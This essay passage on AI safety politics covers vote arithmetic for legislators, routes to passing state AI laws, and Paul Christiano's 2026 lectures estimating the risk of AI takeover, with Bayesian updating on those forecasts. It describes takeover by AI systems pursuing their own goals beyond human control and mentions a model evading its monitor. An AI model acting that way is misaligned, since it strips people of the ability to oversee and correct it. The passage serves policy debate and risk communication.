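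Suppose a district has 100,000 voters, of whom 70,000 favour a rule and 30,000 oppose it. If 1 percent of the supporters and 4 percent of the opponents would switch their vote over the issue, a legislator who backs the rule gains 700 votes and loses 1,200. Persuading 10,000 opponents to support the rule would only make the gains and losses equal, at 800 each. But if 2 percent of the original supporters cared enough to switch, the legislator would gain 1,400 votes, more than the 1,200 lost. A campaign can therefore have more effect by making existing supporters care more than by persuading new ones.

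Most pollsters also ask about regulation in general, but legislators vote on a specific bill. Someone who wants AI regulated may still oppose a federal bill that blocks state laws. Companies that would have to pay to comply follow every clause, as Stigler would have predicted, and can threaten to fund a legislator's opponent.

Leicht describes two ways to pass a law without strong public pressure. A party can adopt the issue and pass a law when it wins power, or legislators can pass a measure that costs little and attracts little attention. In early 2025 he thought neither would work for AI safety, because Republicans associated it with Democrats and Democrats weren't campaigning on it. The state laws that followed fit the second route fairly well. They cost the companies little, and Illinois passed its law almost unanimously. A law that could stop a company from releasing a model would cost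 much more, so it probably needs the support of voters who care about the issue.

### Paul Christiano's three-year warning

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI systems on human feedback, gave three public lectures in Toronto in November 2026, just after joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he began with the claim he considered most important, that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that people could no more stop them than an individual could stop the American military. He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

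A few days later he told Patel (2026), in the interview *Paul Christiano*, that the risk of AI takeover within a year was closer to 10 percent than 1 percent. If developers did not slow down, he thought there was about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year, meaning AI far better than humans at almost everything. He wanted AI companies to stop work on better algorithms until they could protect their models and research secrets from theft. "I think they should stop that right now," he said, as quoted by Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

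Officials can use the dates to see which policies would come too late. Illinois will not require its first audits of frontier models until January 2028, more than a year after the lectures. Someone who believes the estimate of a 10 percent risk in the first year would want an emergency measure before then. A warning that AI might be dangerous someday could never be proved wrong, but it would give officials no reason to hurry.

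The drawback is that people will remember the date. In November 2029 everyone will know whether AI has taken over, but if it hasn't, this will tell them less about Christiano's judgement than they may think. Suppose a listener considers Christiano and a sceptic equally likely to be right, and that the sceptic puts the three-year risk at 1 percent. If companies go at full speed and nothing happens, Christiano's view made that outcome 50 percent likely and the sceptic's made it 99 percent likely. The listener should then give Christiano's view a probability of

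0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.99) = 0.34.

That is a real loss of confidence, from 50 to about 33 percent, but far from a refutation. If the risk in the first year was 10 percent, a single quiet year should lower the listener's confidence only from 50 to about 47 percent.

The forecast of superintelligence is easier to test because nobody has to wait for a catastrophe. If the sceptic gives superintelligence a 2 percent chance of arriving by November 2027 and it does not arrive by then, confidence in Christiano's view should fall to about 40 percent. If it does arrive, confidence should rise to 94 percent, and there may still be time to act.

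A quiet 2029 would also mean less if governments had slowed AI down, since Christiano assumed they would not when he gave his coin-flip odds. Advocates of a pause would say it had worked, critics would say there had never been any danger, and neither side could prove its claim. Christiano could make this dispute easier to settle by writing down now what would count as slowing down.

Few people will hear the conditions attached to a forecast, however. The subtitle of Wells's article was that AI "will probably kill most of us", whereas in the first lecture Christiano had called it "reasonably likely" that many people would die in a takeover or soon after. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) appeared under a headline about a "three-year alarm bell". Constantin's headline identified Christiano as an OpenAI board member, although Patel noted that Christiano was speaking as a private citizen. Forecasters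 can't control headlines, but they can put the condition in the same sentence as the number, so that a journalist would have to remove the condition deliberately.

### Advice for different researchers

The right approach depends first on what the researcher wants to achieve.

| Aim | Advice | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Get the public to care about AI | Start with a harm to an identifiable person, then explain what it has to do with losing control of AI | Experiments support the first half; the second is judgement |
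| Persuade legislators or officials | State the worst risk plainly and bring a specific proposal | History, especially the ozone campaign and California's return to the kill switch |
| Pass a particular law | Find sponsors in both parties, and decide early which clauses are worth losing the bill for | History of the state AI laws, and judgement |
| Win a pause | Say what would start and end it, and avoid disruptive protest | Experiments on other movements for the protest advice; otherwise judgement |
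| Inform the debate without joining it | Publish failures as well as successes, and correct people who misuse the results | Judgement |

Researchers who want to reach the public should not hide their fear of extinction. The experiments are about what to say first, and are not evidence for leaving that fear out. The history of nanotechnology is mildly reassuring, since the fear of grey goo does not seem to have stopped regulators from acting on the toxicologists' more practical warnings.

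Whatever researchers at an AI company say, critics can always respond that the company stands to gain. These researchers should say whether they speak for their employer, disclose any shares they own, and support rules that would burden the company. They should also check which disclosures the law protects before making them. SB 53 protects employees who work on serious safety risks, but not contractors. Academics and staff of independent groups can usually speak more freely, while government advisers may do more good in private as long as officials still listen. This advice is based on judgement, because none of the experiments varied the researcher's employer.

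A warning should be as specific as the evidence supports. A researcher who has watched a model evade its monitor should say how often it happened, under what conditions, and whether anyone has repeated the test. One relying mainly on a forecast should give a probability, a date and an earlier sign to look for, as Christiano did with superintelligence. A researcher who can't yet offer any of these can still say the danger is worth studying, but has little basis for telling legislators which law to pass.
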